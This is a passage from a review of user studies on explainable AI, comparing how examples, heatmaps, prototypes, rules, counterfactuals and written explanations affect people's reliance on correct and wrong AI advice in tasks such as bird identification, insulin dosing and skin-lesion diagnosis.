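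Casolin and colleagues did not test the gaps directly. Judging by the spread in people's scores, and assuming the groups were about equal in size, examples could have widened or narrowed the gap by roughly 15 points. The experiment found no sign that people got better at telling good advice from bad, but it was too small to rule out a useful improvement.

The way Casolin and colleagues calculated the ratios adds some uncertainty. They calculated RAIR and RSR for each person and then averaged them, so that people who made many initial mistakes would not dominate the result. But if a person's first answers are right on all seven images where the AI is right, the AI has no mistakes to correct and their RAIR is undefined. The researchers set undefined scores to 50%. Someone of average skill would have had only about three images that counted towards each ratio, so people who were very good or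 very bad at the task could easily have had none.

This rule pulls every group's average towards 50%, and it could create a false difference between groups if one had more undefined scores than another. The accuracy results, which do not depend on the rule, support the same conclusion. From first to final answers, accuracy rose by 7.2 points without an explanation, 7.3 with examples, 4.1 with heatmaps and 5.5 with both. Because the AI was wrong so often, a substantial improvement in telling good advice from bad should have produced a visibly larger gain.

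All four groups ended up significantly more accurate on average than both the AI and their own first answers. This is called complementary performance, and it occurred even without explanations. However, the results differed by participants' initial accuracy. People who started below the AI's accuracy improved with advice but did not beat the AI. Those who started at or above its accuracy beat it, but only those without explanations also improved on their own first answers, and the evidence for that improvement was weak.

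### Guessing what the AI had predicted

In the second part of the experiment, the same people saw four new birds with explanations but without the AI's suggestions, and tried to guess what the AI had predicted. The AI was right about two and wrong about two. Casolin and colleagues also varied the quality of the explanations. They counted examples as high-quality if both photographs showed the species the AI had predicted, and as low-quality if only one did. They gave each image's heatmap the same grade as its examples.

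When the AI was wrong and the explanation was high-quality, people who saw examples guessed the AI's prediction correctly 34 percentage points more often than people who saw heatmaps. When the AI was right and the explanation was low-quality, the examples group guessed correctly 29 points less often than the heatmap group. Both differences were significant, but the experiment used only one image for each combination of explanation quality and AI correctness, so the particular image could have affected either result.

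Good examples helped because two photographs of the predicted species nearly reveal the answer, whereas a heatmap on a misidentified bird marks its head or wing without showing which other species the AI has confused it with. But in the first part of the experiment, as in most real uses, people could already see the AI's suggestion and needed to know whether it was right. Casolin and colleagues acknowledge that people could work out what the AI had predicted without understanding why.

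The way the examples were chosen may explain how they could make the AI's errors more predictable and yet more persuasive. Ten of the 12 images in the first part had high-quality examples. When the AI was wrong about one of those birds, people saw two photographs of the wrong species, which the program had selected for their similarity to the bird as measured by the network. If people can also see the resemblance, the photographs look like evidence for the wrong answer.

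### Consistent examples persuade experts of wrong advice

*The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2024) tested this more directly by varying whether the explanation agreed with the advice. Its 136 participants, many from birdwatching and conservation groups, identified 12 birds before and after seeing the AI's suggestion. An initial test classed 83 of them as experts and 53 as non-experts. About half saw three similar photographs with each suggestion, and the others saw a sentence written by a language model, such as one describing a yellow belly with black stripes.

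The AI was right about six birds and wrong about six. In each set, half of the explanations were correct and half were incorrect. Morrison and colleagues call an example-based explanation correct if all three photographs show the species the AI predicted, even if that prediction is wrong. In an incorrect explanation, at least two of the photographs show other species. "Consistent" and "mismatched" are clearer names, because a "correct" explanation of wrong advice has three photographs of the wrong species.

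Consistent examples made experts more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was wrong. Experts kept 57% of their correct first answers when the examples were mismatched, but only 29% when they were consistent, a significant difference. When the AI was right, consistent examples raised experts' RAIR by 16 points, though this was only weakly significant (p = 0.10). On these figures, consistent examples increased switching to wrong advice more than switching to correct advice, narrowing the gap between the two by 12 points.

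One sentence in the paper gives the opposite direction for the effect on RSR, but the paper's statistical estimates and the rest of its discussion agree with the figures given here.

Examples that don't match the AI's answer can help people notice an error, and sometimes they show the right answer. When the AI mistook a Tennessee warbler for an orange-crowned warbler, its three example photographs were all of Tennessee warblers. An expert who recognised them would have had good reason to reject the AI's answer. But examples can also fail to match when the AI is right. For a correctly identified Nashville warbler, the photographs showed a painted bunting, a yellow-breasted chat and an American redstart. People seem to have treated agreement among the photographs as a sign of reliability, which would help them only if the photographs agreed more often when the advice was correct. Morrison and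 colleagues removed any such relationship by making half of the explanations consistent when the advice was correct and half when it was wrong.

Non-experts also corrected more of their mistakes with consistent examples, by 26 points. Their RSR hardly changed, but that is weak evidence on whether consistent examples misled them. Non-experts who saw examples gave only 25 correct first answers, about 8% of the total. If the AI was wrong on half of those images, their RSR depends on only about a dozen decisions. Their final accuracy was 37% with mismatched examples and 49% with consistent ones. The latter is almost the same as the AI's 50%, as expected if they mostly copied its answers.

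Expertise helped overall. Experts kept significantly more of their correct answers than non-experts, and with examples their final accuracy of about 55% was higher than both the AI's accuracy and that of their own first answers. But experts were still misled when the photographs agreed with a wrong suggestion. This complicates Wang and Yin's idea that explanations work better for people who know the subject, because confirming that three photographs show the same species does not establish that the bird being identified belongs to it.

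The sentences, even those with factual errors, had no comparable effect on experts or non-experts. Morrison and colleagues decline to say whether examples or sentences are better, because their experiment was not designed to compare them. The experiment also had no group that saw advice without an explanation, so although the results show that people respond to the content of examples, they don't show whether people would have done better without any.

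Written explanations can still cause overreliance in other settings. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) reports an experiment in which 85 healthcare practitioners examined chest X-rays with AI advice. Explanations in ordinary language made them rely on the advice too much, and adding heatmaps to the text reduced this effect. In Casolin and colleagues' experiment, adding SHAP highlighting to the examples brought no measurable benefit. A heatmap can show that a sentence about a lung refers to an irrelevant part of the X-ray, whereas highlighting the wings of two similar birds mostly draws attention to their resemblance.

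### Everyday objects and dog breeds

If examples mislead people because of resemblance, they should work better when the AI confuses things that look different to people. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, ran the same comparison on an easier and a harder set of images. The easier set came from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, about half of them man-made objects. The harder set contained 120 breeds of dog. The AI was ResNet-34, an image classifier that labels about 73% of ImageNet photographs correctly.

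After excluding people who failed simple test questions, the researchers had 161 participants for ImageNet and 159 for dogs. In a single-decision design, each person saw 30 images with the AI's label and its confidence, and said whether the label was right. Everyone, including the control group, first read a definition of the predicted category and saw three typical photographs of it. The control group therefore already had some examples, and the nearest-neighbour group differed only in also seeing the three photographs from the predicted category that most resembled the image being judged.

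Three other groups saw heatmaps. GradCAM uses the network's internal activity to locate the parts of the image that raised the score for the predicted category. Extremal perturbation searches for the small set of pixels that best preserves that score when everything else is obscured. The third heatmap served as a kind of placebo, because it came from a separate program that finds the most prominent object in a picture and uses no information from the classifier.

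The table shows how often people accepted correct and wrong labels on ordinary images, with gaps calculated before rounding.

| What people saw with the label and confidence | ImageNet: correct accepted | ImageNet: wrong accepted | ImageNet: gap | Dogs: correct accepted | Dogs: wrong accepted | Dogs: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 86% | 39% | 46 points | 75% | 58% | 17 points |
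| GradCAM heatmap | 89% | 41% | 49 points | 78% | 61% | 17 points |
| Extremal perturbation heatmap | 87% | 40% | 47 points | 79% | 68% | 12 points |
| Prominent-object heatmap | 84% | 40% | 44 points | 71% | 54% | 17 points |
| Nearest neighbours | 89% | 37% | 53 points | 80% | 67% | 13 points |

On ImageNet, people shown nearest neighbours accepted more correct labels and fewer wrong ones, which widened the gap between the two acceptance rates by 6 points. On dogs, they accepted more labels of both kinds, but the increase was larger for wrong labels, so the gap narrowed by 4 points. Each group made only about 300 to 350 decisions of each kind, so chance could have produced either change, though the difference between the two datasets fits what the pictures showed.

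The AI labelled a bee-eater in one ImageNet photograph as a lorikeet. The nearest neighbours were lorikeets with a distinctive blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked, so anyone could see that something was wrong. When the AI confused two dog breeds, the nearest neighbours often looked almost identical to the dog in the photograph, and most people could not tell them apart. Bird species pose the same problem, which may be why Casolin and colleagues found a pattern closer to the one for dogs.

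Heatmaps had little effect on either set, except that extremal perturbation led people to accept more wrong labels on dogs. On ImageNet, accuracy did not differ significantly among the three heatmap groups, even though one of the heatmaps had no connection to the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues point out that heatmaps often highlight the main object whether or not the AI has labelled it correctly. A heatmap centred on a bird shows that the AI was responding to the bird, but gives no reason to prefer "lorikeet" to "bee-eater".

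Computer scientists often score heatmaps by how well they cover the object a person outlined. For GradCAM on ImageNet, these scores correlated only weakly with people's accuracy (about 0.2), and in the other cases they had almost no correlation with it.

The benefit on ImageNet came mainly from errors that people already had reason to doubt because the AI's confidence score was low. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, people who saw nearest neighbours rejected 89% of its labels, compared with 79% for people who saw only the confidence score. When it was wrong but had high confidence, the figures were 45% and 43%, so neighbours did little to expose the errors people were most likely to miss.

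### Accuracy depends on the mix of images

The reported effect of nearest neighbours on dogs reverses when the share of wrong labels changes. The experiment included both ordinary images and adversarial ones, which the researchers had altered slightly to make the classifier fail, so about two-thirds of the labels people saw were wrong. On this mix, people who saw nearest neighbours were 57.2% accurate on dogs, significantly worse than the 61.7% for people who saw only the label and confidence.

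Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how accurate each group would have been on ordinary dog photographs in their natural proportions, where the classifier is usually right. People shown nearest neighbours were the most accurate, at 82.9%, compared with 81.1% for a simple rule that accepts any label with a confidence of at least 50%. People shown only confidence scores, or confidence scores with heatmaps, were less accurate than this rule.

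The reversal follows from the accuracy formula. Correct, high-confidence labels make up 71% of the natural mix, and people accepted 97% of them with nearest neighbours but 87% without. That difference alone adds more than 7 points of accuracy. On the experimental mix, where most labels are wrong, the same readiness to accept labels lowered accuracy.

On ImageNet, nearest neighbours did well on both mixes. People who saw them were 76.1% accurate, compared with 72.4% for people who saw only the label and confidence and 72.6% for people with GradCAM. The difference from GradCAM was statistically significant. On adversarial ImageNet images, people with neighbours were right 75% of the time, about 4 points better than people who saw only the confidence score. Every label in that set was wrong, so accepting more of them could not have produced the gain.

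Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet comparison with 11 machine learning researchers. The six who saw nearest neighbours were 76.7% accurate, and the five who saw GradCAM were 68.0% accurate. With so few people, this adds little to the main result, but it suggests that knowing how heatmaps work is not enough to make them useful.

### Mushrooms that are safe to pick

Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2022) also found evidence in favour of examples. In *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, they asked 501 people to make decisions about picking mushrooms with an AI's help. The experiment compared GradCAM heatmaps, nearest-neighbour examples and a list of visual concepts that parts of the network respond to. The examples improved people's decisions the most. According to Casolin and colleagues' summary, the heatmaps had no significant effect, and the examples helped only when the AI's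 advice was wrong.

This is the opposite of the result with birds, where examples made people accept more wrong advice. It also suggests that people were better at telling good advice from bad. The experiment had 501 participants, nearly twice as many as Casolin and colleagues' experiment.

The bird and mushroom experiments may disagree because of the individual pictures they used. Humer and colleagues found that effects varied from one mushroom to another, and that all kinds of explanation worked best when they gave people a reason to doubt wrong advice or to trust correct advice. An example can give people a reason to doubt the AI if it mistakes a mushroom for a species with an obviously different cap or stem. If the two species look alike, an example can make the wrong advice more convincing. An average over a handful of items therefore depends heavily on which errors the researchers included,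 so the disagreement need not mean that people used examples differently.

In an earlier experiment by the same group, reported in *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior* (Leichtmann, Humer and Hinterreiter), some participants saw both heatmaps and examples with an AI's mushroom identifications. They made better decisions than participants who saw no explanations, and their trust was more appropriate. The benefit might have come from the examples alone, as the later experiment suggests. Neither knowledge about mushrooms nor a lesson on how the AI worked had a detectable effect on performance.

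### Prototype networks

A nearest neighbour is a whole photograph that a program finds after the AI has made its prediction. Prototype networks instead use examples to make the prediction. During training, ProtoPNet learns small image patches for each class, such as the wing or breast of a particular bird species. To classify a new photograph, it finds the part that best matches each patch, scores the similarity, and predicts the class with the highest weighted total of these scores. ProtoTree arranges its patches in a decision tree and reaches a species by checking at each step whether a patch appears in the photograph.

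In principle, these explanations avoid a weakness of heatmaps and nearest neighbours because they show the comparisons that determined the prediction. A person could reject a prediction if its matches looked poor. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested whether people can do this. They ran 19 studies with 50 people each, covering the two prototype networks and two kinds of heatmap. One was GradCAM, and the other came from BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small regions of an image and shows where the evidence lies.

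The main studies used photographs of 200 bird species. Kim and colleagues hid the species names so that people had to judge each prediction from its explanation, not from what they already knew. In the agreement task, people saw one prediction with its explanation and said whether they thought the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible species and picked the species they thought was right, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

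| Explanation | Agreement: correct accepted | Agreement: wrong accepted | Agreement: gap | Distinction: right choice when the model was right | Distinction: right choice when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 points | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet heatmap | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 points | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet prototypes | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 points | 54.5% | No result |
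| ProtoTree prototypes | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 points | 33.8% | No result |

People accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. ProtoPNet had the widest gap between acceptance of correct and wrong predictions, at about 20 points. The gap for BagNet's heatmaps was almost as wide, and ProtoTree's was the narrowest. Two methods of the same type differed more from each other than the best prototype method did from the best heatmap method, so the agreement results do not show that prototypes are generally better or worse than heatmaps.

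BagNet's advantage over GradCAM did not hold for other images either. When Kim and colleagues repeated the agreement task on ImageNet, the gap was about 16 points with GradCAM and 2 points with BagNet.

People may have reached 71.2% with GradCAM on the distinction task by using the heatmaps to work out which species the model had predicted, then choosing that species as the correct one. Kim and colleagues also asked people which of the four species they thought the model had predicted. With GradCAM, they identified it 69% of the time when the model was right and 54% when it was wrong. Choosing the model's prediction would make people accurate when the model was right and inaccurate when it was wrong. Their accuracy on the model's errors was 26.4%, about the same as guessing.

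Kim and colleagues report distinction results for the prototype networks only for cases where the model was right. The 54.5% with ProtoPNet could come from recognising good matches, or from spotting the model's preferred answer, as people apparently did with GradCAM. Without results on the model's errors, we can't tell which. The agreement task is better evidence on whether ProtoPNet's explanations help people detect mistakes, and in that task people still believed 54% of the wrong predictions.

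A likely reason is that the networks measure similarity differently from the way people judge it. Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate how similar each prototype was to the matching part of the photograph. The ratings had almost no correlation with the model's own similarity scores for ProtoTree (0.06), and no significant relationship with them for ProtoPNet. How convincing a match looks to a person may therefore be a poor guide to how much it contributed to the prediction. Even when a network really uses its prototypes, they do not help people check its reasoning if people cannot see the similarities it responds to.

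Participants understood decision trees, answering 86.5% of questions about a simple one correctly. But when they had to find the first step they disagreed with in ProtoTree's reasoning, they judged its predictions correctly only 53% of the time, no better than chance.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that these tests were unfair to prototype methods. Participants did not see how strongly each prototype matched the image, although many of these networks depend on that information. They also had to give detailed ratings of vague qualities such as similarity, which people interpret differently. The objection has some merit, because a person who sees ten matches without their scores cannot tell which mattered most.

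However, Kim and colleagues had removed these details because pilot studies showed they were hard to follow. A full ProtoPNet explanation of one prediction contains ten prototypes, the photographs they came from, ten heatmaps, and a similarity score and weight for each match. ProtoTree requires up to ten decisions, of which participants made only the last two. Even the simplified ProtoPNet studies took nearly 14 minutes on average, about twice as long as the GradCAM studies. A display faithful enough to satisfy the critics might take too long to read in ordinary use.

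The study is also limited as evidence about advice because participants saw no species names. People normally see the AI's answer and can compare it with their own knowledge. Kim and colleagues could not include a group without explanations, because its members would have had nothing to judge. The results therefore show how well people can detect errors from explanations alone, not whether adding prototypes to advice works better than giving the advice without explanations.

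### Prototype studies from 2025 and 2026

There is no clear evidence yet that newer prototype methods help people catch more errors. *EPIC* (2025) presents a way to add prototype explanations to an already trained image classifier. In its user study, on ImageNet and bird photographs, people recognised correct predictions significantly better than chance but had difficulty identifying wrong ones. The paper notes that this is also common with other kinds of explanation.

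Other recent studies test whether people understand the prototypes. In *DisParQ* (2026), 120 people looked at a visual concept that a model had learned and chose the matching region in a new photograph. The odds of a correct choice were 1.5 times higher with the new method than with PIP-Net, an earlier prototype network. *ProDG* (2026) describes a study in which people chose which of two explanations better fitted an image. One explanation used the classes that the model had rated most likely, and the other used random classes. Both tasks address the mismatch that Kim and colleagues found, since people can hardly check a comparison if they don't recognise the things compared. But a person might match every prototype to the right part of a bird and still accept the model's answer when it names the wrong species.

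*Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of prototype methods for medical images, identifies only one study in which clinicians used such a model to make decisions. Ten clinicians estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images, first on their own, then with predictions from a model based on ProtoPNet, and then with its explanations as well. The survey recommends comparing explanations with predictions alone as the last of five tests for a prototype explanation, after checks that include whether the prototype affects the prediction and makes clinical sense. A study in this order would also need a group that continued with predictions alone, to separate the effect of the explanations from that of practice.

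## Health-advice experiments with rules, examples and counterfactuals

*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) provides the most direct comparison of rules with examples. Participants imagined they had type 1 diabetes, which people manage by taking insulin to control their blood sugar. Before each meal, a computer system advised them to take a higher or lower dose than usual because of factors such as planned exercise, hours of sleep or the temperature. They then chose a dose. The participants did not have diabetes, so they had little knowledge of their own to check the advice against.

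The researchers wrote both the system's rules and its explanations by hand. A rule explanation gave the condition behind the advice and a condition that would have changed it, so it was partly a counterfactual. An example explanation described two past situations, one where the same advice had proved correct and one where different advice had been correct. In the paper's illustration, the rule is that the system advises a lower dose below 10 degrees and a normal dose above 30. The matching examples are yesterday, when it was 7 degrees, and a day two months ago, when it was 31.

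### Rules and examples for insulin doses

Van der Waa and colleagues ran two experiments with 45 people each, split equally into groups that got rules, examples or no explanation. The first tested understanding. After 18 practice cases, participants read 30 new situations, predicted what the system would advise, and said which of three factors would decide that advice.

People who had seen rules identified the deciding factor significantly more often than either other group, but neither rules nor examples significantly improved people's predictions of the advice. People who had seen rules also felt they understood the system better than people without explanations did, though this feeling had almost no correlation with how well they predicted the advice. The task may have been too easy for explanations to help much, since people without them already identified the deciding factor nearly 70%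 of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

The second experiment tested what people did with advice that was sometimes wrong. The system was right in two-thirds of cases, and its errors followed a pattern because some of its thresholds were wrong. For example, the correct dose was higher when the temperature was above 26 degrees, but the system used a threshold of 31. Participants first worked through 18 practice cases with feedback, which taught them that the advice could be wrong, and then chose doses in 30 more cases.

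Neither rules nor examples made people significantly more accurate, although a rule should have been very useful here because it stated the threshold. Someone who had learned from the feedback that 28 degrees called for a higher dose could see that a threshold of 31 was too high. Both rules and examples made people follow the advice significantly more often than people without explanations (p = 0.049 for rules and p < 0.001 for examples). The result for rules excludes one participant who had followed only a third of the advice, and van der Waa and colleagues note that this exclusion affected the outcome. Examples appeared more persuasive than rules, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.068).

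According to van der Waa and colleagues, the explanations seemed to persuade people to follow advice even when it was wrong. The researchers did not report acceptance separately for correct and wrong advice, but the accuracy results support this reading. If the explanations had made people accept more correct advice but no more wrong advice, accuracy would have risen as much as acceptance. Acceptance rose significantly, but accuracy rose only slightly.

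The accuracy formula also predicts a small gain if people simply accepted more advice, right and wrong alike, because accuracy rises by only a third as much as acceptance when two-thirds of the advice is right. However, with 15 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement in people's ability to tell good advice from bad.

The anchor rules that Alufaisan and colleagues tested on recidivism and income had no detectable effect on how often people followed the advice. The insulin rules may have been more persuasive because they were short and based on a single familiar factor. Several participants still found that the explanations lacked a causal reason. A rule that mentions hot weather doesn't explain why heat should affect the dose, so a reader can't judge whether the threshold makes sense.

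### Similar patients and feature scores in pregnancy care

A 2022 experiment in Ireland compared examples with feature attributions among 25 clinicians (19 obstetricians, four dietitians and two midwives). The clinicians estimated pregnant women's risk of developing gestational diabetes. A support vector machine classified each woman as high-risk or low-risk from five facts, including her age, weight and family history.

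Each practitioner assessed four women, first alone and then with the system's prediction and an explanation. The explanation was a bar chart of SHAP scores for two of the women and the most similar past patient for the other two. In each pair, one prediction was correct and one was wrong.

The researchers measured acceptance by weight of advice, counting "high risk" as advice to answer 100% and "low risk" as advice to answer 0%. This is rather strict, because a practitioner who moves from 20% to 60% after a high-risk prediction scores only 0.5, even though they now agree that the risk is above half.

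Practitioners moved substantially towards the predictions with both types of explanation, and the size of the shift did not differ significantly between the two (p = 0.78). But an average shift can't show whether people followed the right advice. Someone who fully adopts every correct prediction and ignores every wrong one can have the same average weight of advice as someone who moves halfway every time.

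The researchers therefore also compared how far practitioners moved towards correct and wrong predictions. Practitioners did not move significantly further towards the correct ones with either type of explanation. When shown similar patients, they moved further towards the wrong ones, though this could be chance. Each average comes from only 25 estimates, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the explanation types. It also had no group that saw predictions without explanations.

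The similar patients would have made errors hard to spot, because the program picked the most similar past patient whose outcome matched the prediction. A woman wrongly classed as high-risk therefore always appeared beside a patient who had developed the condition. If the program had chosen by similarity alone, the past patient's outcome might sometimes have contradicted the prediction. The insulin examples had the same limitation, because they never included a similar situation in which the advice had failed.

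### Counterfactuals for assessing stroke patients

A counterfactual at least describes a case that the AI would have judged differently. *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (Lee and Chew, 2023) tested whether this makes people more critical of wrong advice. Seven therapists and ten students with no experience in stroke rehabilitation watched videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth as if drinking. They assessed how far each patient could move and whether the patient compensated, for example by leaning the trunk.

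The advice came from a small neural network that used measurements of the patients' joints. One display showed the three features with the highest SHAP scores, on a chart comparing the patient's affected and unaffected sides. The other added text from DiCE describing what changes to those features would alter the AI's assessment. The experiment tested adding counterfactuals to feature attributions, so it can't show how counterfactuals would work alone.

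Each participant made eight assessments with each display, giving a first answer before seeing the AI's. Lee and Chew chose the cases so that the AI was right on three of each eight and wrong on five. They report changes in acceptance as shares of all decisions, but the table below gives them as shares of the correct or wrong outputs each group saw.

| Change when the display added counterfactuals | Therapists | Lay people |
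|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong outputs | −31 points (11 of 35) | −56 points (28 of 50) |
| Acceptance of correct outputs | −29 points (6 of 21) | −13 points (4 of 30) |
| Discrimination | +3 points | +43 points |

Counterfactuals reduced therapists' overreliance on the AI but increased their underreliance by almost the same amount. The therapists became more sceptical of the AI, with little sign that they got better at telling its correct outputs from its wrong ones. Lay people also rejected more correct outputs, but their acceptance of wrong ones fell by about four times as much.

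The 21% reduction in overreliance that Lee and Chew report is actually the net gain in right decisions. Across both groups, people accepted 39 fewer wrong outputs and 10 fewer correct ones, a net gain of 29 right decisions out of 136.

The gain also depends on the AI's error rate. The AI was wrong in five of every eight cases, so people could become more accurate just by accepting less advice. By the accuracy formula, lower acceptance accounts for about 8 of the therapists' 9 points of improvement and about 10 of the lay people's 30. If the AI had been right 80% of the time and people had changed their acceptance rates by the same amounts, therapists would have become about 17 points less accurate with counterfactuals, and lay people's accuracy would have stayed about the same.

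Another set of results makes the large improvement among lay people harder to interpret. Lee and Chew also compared people's first and final answers using the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. On cases where the AI was wrong, seeing its output lowered lay people's scores by 18.0 points with feature scores alone and by 14.0 points with counterfactuals added. Therapists' scores fell by 8.6 and 2.8 points, respectively.

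These differences of 4 and 6 points are much smaller than one would expect if counterfactuals had cut acceptance of wrong outputs by 56 and 31 points. One possible reason is that people did better on the cases in the counterfactual condition before they saw the AI's output, which could happen if the two displays used different videos and one set was easier. The F1 score also differs from a simple count of right decisions, so the figures don't settle the matter.

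The sample was so small that two therapists could account for the whole fall of six acceptances, since each therapist saw only three correct outputs with each display. If every decision were independent, the change in discrimination would have a standard error of up to about 20 points for therapists and 16 for lay people. The apparent difference between the groups is therefore uncertain, although the increase in right decisions among lay people was statistically significant.

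People also took longer with counterfactuals, spending 75 seconds on each decision compared with 57 without, and found the counterfactual display more frustrating. Their average trust in the AI was 45 out of 100 with counterfactuals and 74 without. Lee and Chew regard the lower figure as better calibrated because the AI was right on only 37.5% of the cases. But the question asked how much people trusted the system, not how often they thought it was right, so the closer match may be a coincidence.

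The result for lay people is consistent with Cau and Spano's loan experiment, in which counterfactuals seemed to help people reject wrong recommendations. However, counterfactuals do not always make people more cautious. In the house-price experiment in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, the interval version increased reliance, and that paper cites earlier studies with conflicting results on whether counterfactuals affect trust.

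### Heatmaps, similar images and written explanations for skin conditions

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger experiments. In one, 623 members of the public looked at 12 photographs of skin and decided whether each showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a nevus, an ordinary mole. The AI was right on ten photographs and wrong on two. One group saw only the AI's prediction and confidence. The other groups also saw a GradCAM heatmap, similar images, or an explanation by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can interpret pictures.

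The table shows how people's answers changed when they saw the AI's prediction. Because there were only two possible diagnoses, the increase in agreement with wrong predictions equals the fall in accuracy on those images.

| What people saw with the photograph | Agreement with correct predictions | Agreement with wrong predictions | Discrimination | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 points | +14.6 points | −6.0 points | +4.8 points |
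| Heatmap as well | +9.5 points | +15.3 points | −5.8 points | +5.5 points |
| Similar images as well | +10.9 points | +17.0 points | −6.1 points | +6.3 points |
| GPT-4V explanation as well | +13.4 points | +21.1 points | −7.7 points | +7.7 points |

Discrimination fell even when people saw the prediction without an explanation. People already agreed with most of the correct predictions before seeing them, so they had more room to move towards the wrong ones. Measuring the effect of each explanation therefore requires comparing it with the prediction alone.

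Similar images raised agreement with correct predictions by 2.3 points and with wrong ones by 2.4 points, almost exactly as if they had made all advice slightly more persuasive. Heatmaps had even less effect. Written explanations raised agreement with correct predictions by 4.8 points and with wrong ones by 6.5, and they reduced accuracy on the AI's errors significantly more than the prediction alone did (p = 0.035). The group given written explanations still had the highest overall accuracy, because the AI was usually right, but overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the four groups.

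The similar images always had the same label as the AI's prediction, so they supported every error, just as the similar patients did in the Irish experiment. GPT-4V also wrote its explanations to justify the prediction. When the AI mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a recognised warning sign of melanoma, but a lay reader may not know that harmless moles can have it too. Xu and colleagues' instructions to GPT-4V may also have encouraged a confident tone.

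Xu and colleagues suggest that tools for the public could use similar images instead of written explanations, because images encourage people to compare cases actively. Judging by their figures, similar images would do less harm than written explanations when the AI is wrong, but also help less when it is right. Xu and colleagues offer no evidence that similar images help people tell right predictions from wrong ones better than a prediction alone.

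### Whether medical training protects against wrong advice

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, which was to type up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. The AI was right about 79% of the time. Without the AI, the physicians put the correct diagnosis first in only 11.5% of cases. Seeing the AI's prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and seeing it with a written explanation raised it by 17.7. Zewe writes in the news report *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best with the prediction alone, but the 8-point difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

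Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever explanation came with them. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resisted the AI's errors by relying on their own expertise, but this is hard to establish because about 88% of first diagnoses were already wrong. A physician who replaced a wrong first diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have followed bad advice without becoming less accurate, so most overreliance would not show up in the accuracy figures.

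Xu and colleagues also gave the task to 320 medical students to check whether its difficulty explained the difference from lay people. The students relied more on the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also more likely to be "deferential", defined as answering correctly only when the AI was correct.

This definition doesn't distinguish deference from lack of skill. Suppose a physician ignores the AI and diagnoses 11.5% of images correctly, whether or not the AI is right. If the AI gets two images wrong, the chance that this physician also gets both wrong is 0.885 × 0.885, or about 78%. This physician would therefore usually count as deferential. Counting how often physicians and students adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis would be a better test.

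Xu and colleagues also found that deferential people had been less accurate before they saw the AI's advice. This follows partly from the definition of deferential, since more skilled people are more likely to be right at least once when the AI is wrong. The finding is still plausible, because people who know less have more reason to accept advice and are less able to check it.

Half of the participants saw the AI's prediction before giving their own answer. Among physicians with written explanations, seeing the prediction first raised the share classed as deferential by 19 points. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article about the version of the study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, describes this as a weak point in physicians' resistance to errors. However, the order did not significantly affect final accuracy for physicians or lay people.

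Lead author Xuhai "Orson" Xu told Zewe that clinicians check the AI against a diagnosis they already have in mind, whereas non-experts may use the same explanation to form their opinion. Wang and Yin similarly suggest that explanations help people who know enough to check them. Lee and Chew's therapists also lost less accuracy than lay people when the AI was wrong. But expertise only helps if the explanation contains something an expert can recognise as a mistake. The practitioners in the Irish experiment did not follow correct predictions significantly more than wrong ones, and expert birdwatchers were more easily misled when example photographs agreed with a wrong identification.

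Specialists can benefit somewhat from explanations. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a 2025 study of 76 dermatologists, found that their balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when explanations were added. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas detected and the share of harmless moles correctly identified. The improvement was significant, but only 34 of the dermatologists did better with explanations, and 20 did worse. The averages don't show whether the gain came from accepting more correct predictions or rejecting more wrong ones.

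Individual differences were even more striking in the ultrasound experiment mentioned earlier, from *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025). The ten clinicians had no training in estimating the age of fetuses by eye. Their average error was 23.5 days alone, 15.7 days with the model's prediction, and 14.3 days with prototype explanations as well, though the last reduction was not significant.

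Nicolson and colleagues counted reliance as appropriate if people used the model's estimate when it was closer to the truth than their own, or did not use it when it was further away. Reliance was appropriate 65.8% of the time with predictions alone and 69.2% with explanations, but the difference was again not significant.

Individual clinicians reacted to the explanations in opposite ways, which the averages hid. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% with explanations, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Neither age nor clinical experience predicted whose estimates would improve.

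## Think-aloud studies of how people use examples, feature scores and counterfactuals

Nicolson and colleagues found that clinicians reacted to the same explanations in opposite ways, but could not tell why from their measurements. In a think-aloud study, people say what they are thinking as they decide, so researchers can see how they use an explanation. Chen and colleagues used this method in 2023 to compare nearest neighbours with feature attributions. People caught about twice as many of the AI's errors when they saw neighbours, mostly in cases where they could see that the AI had also been wrong about similar people. In a 2022 think-aloud study, judges first misread counterfactuals and then ignored them.

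### Two neighbours or a set of LIME scores

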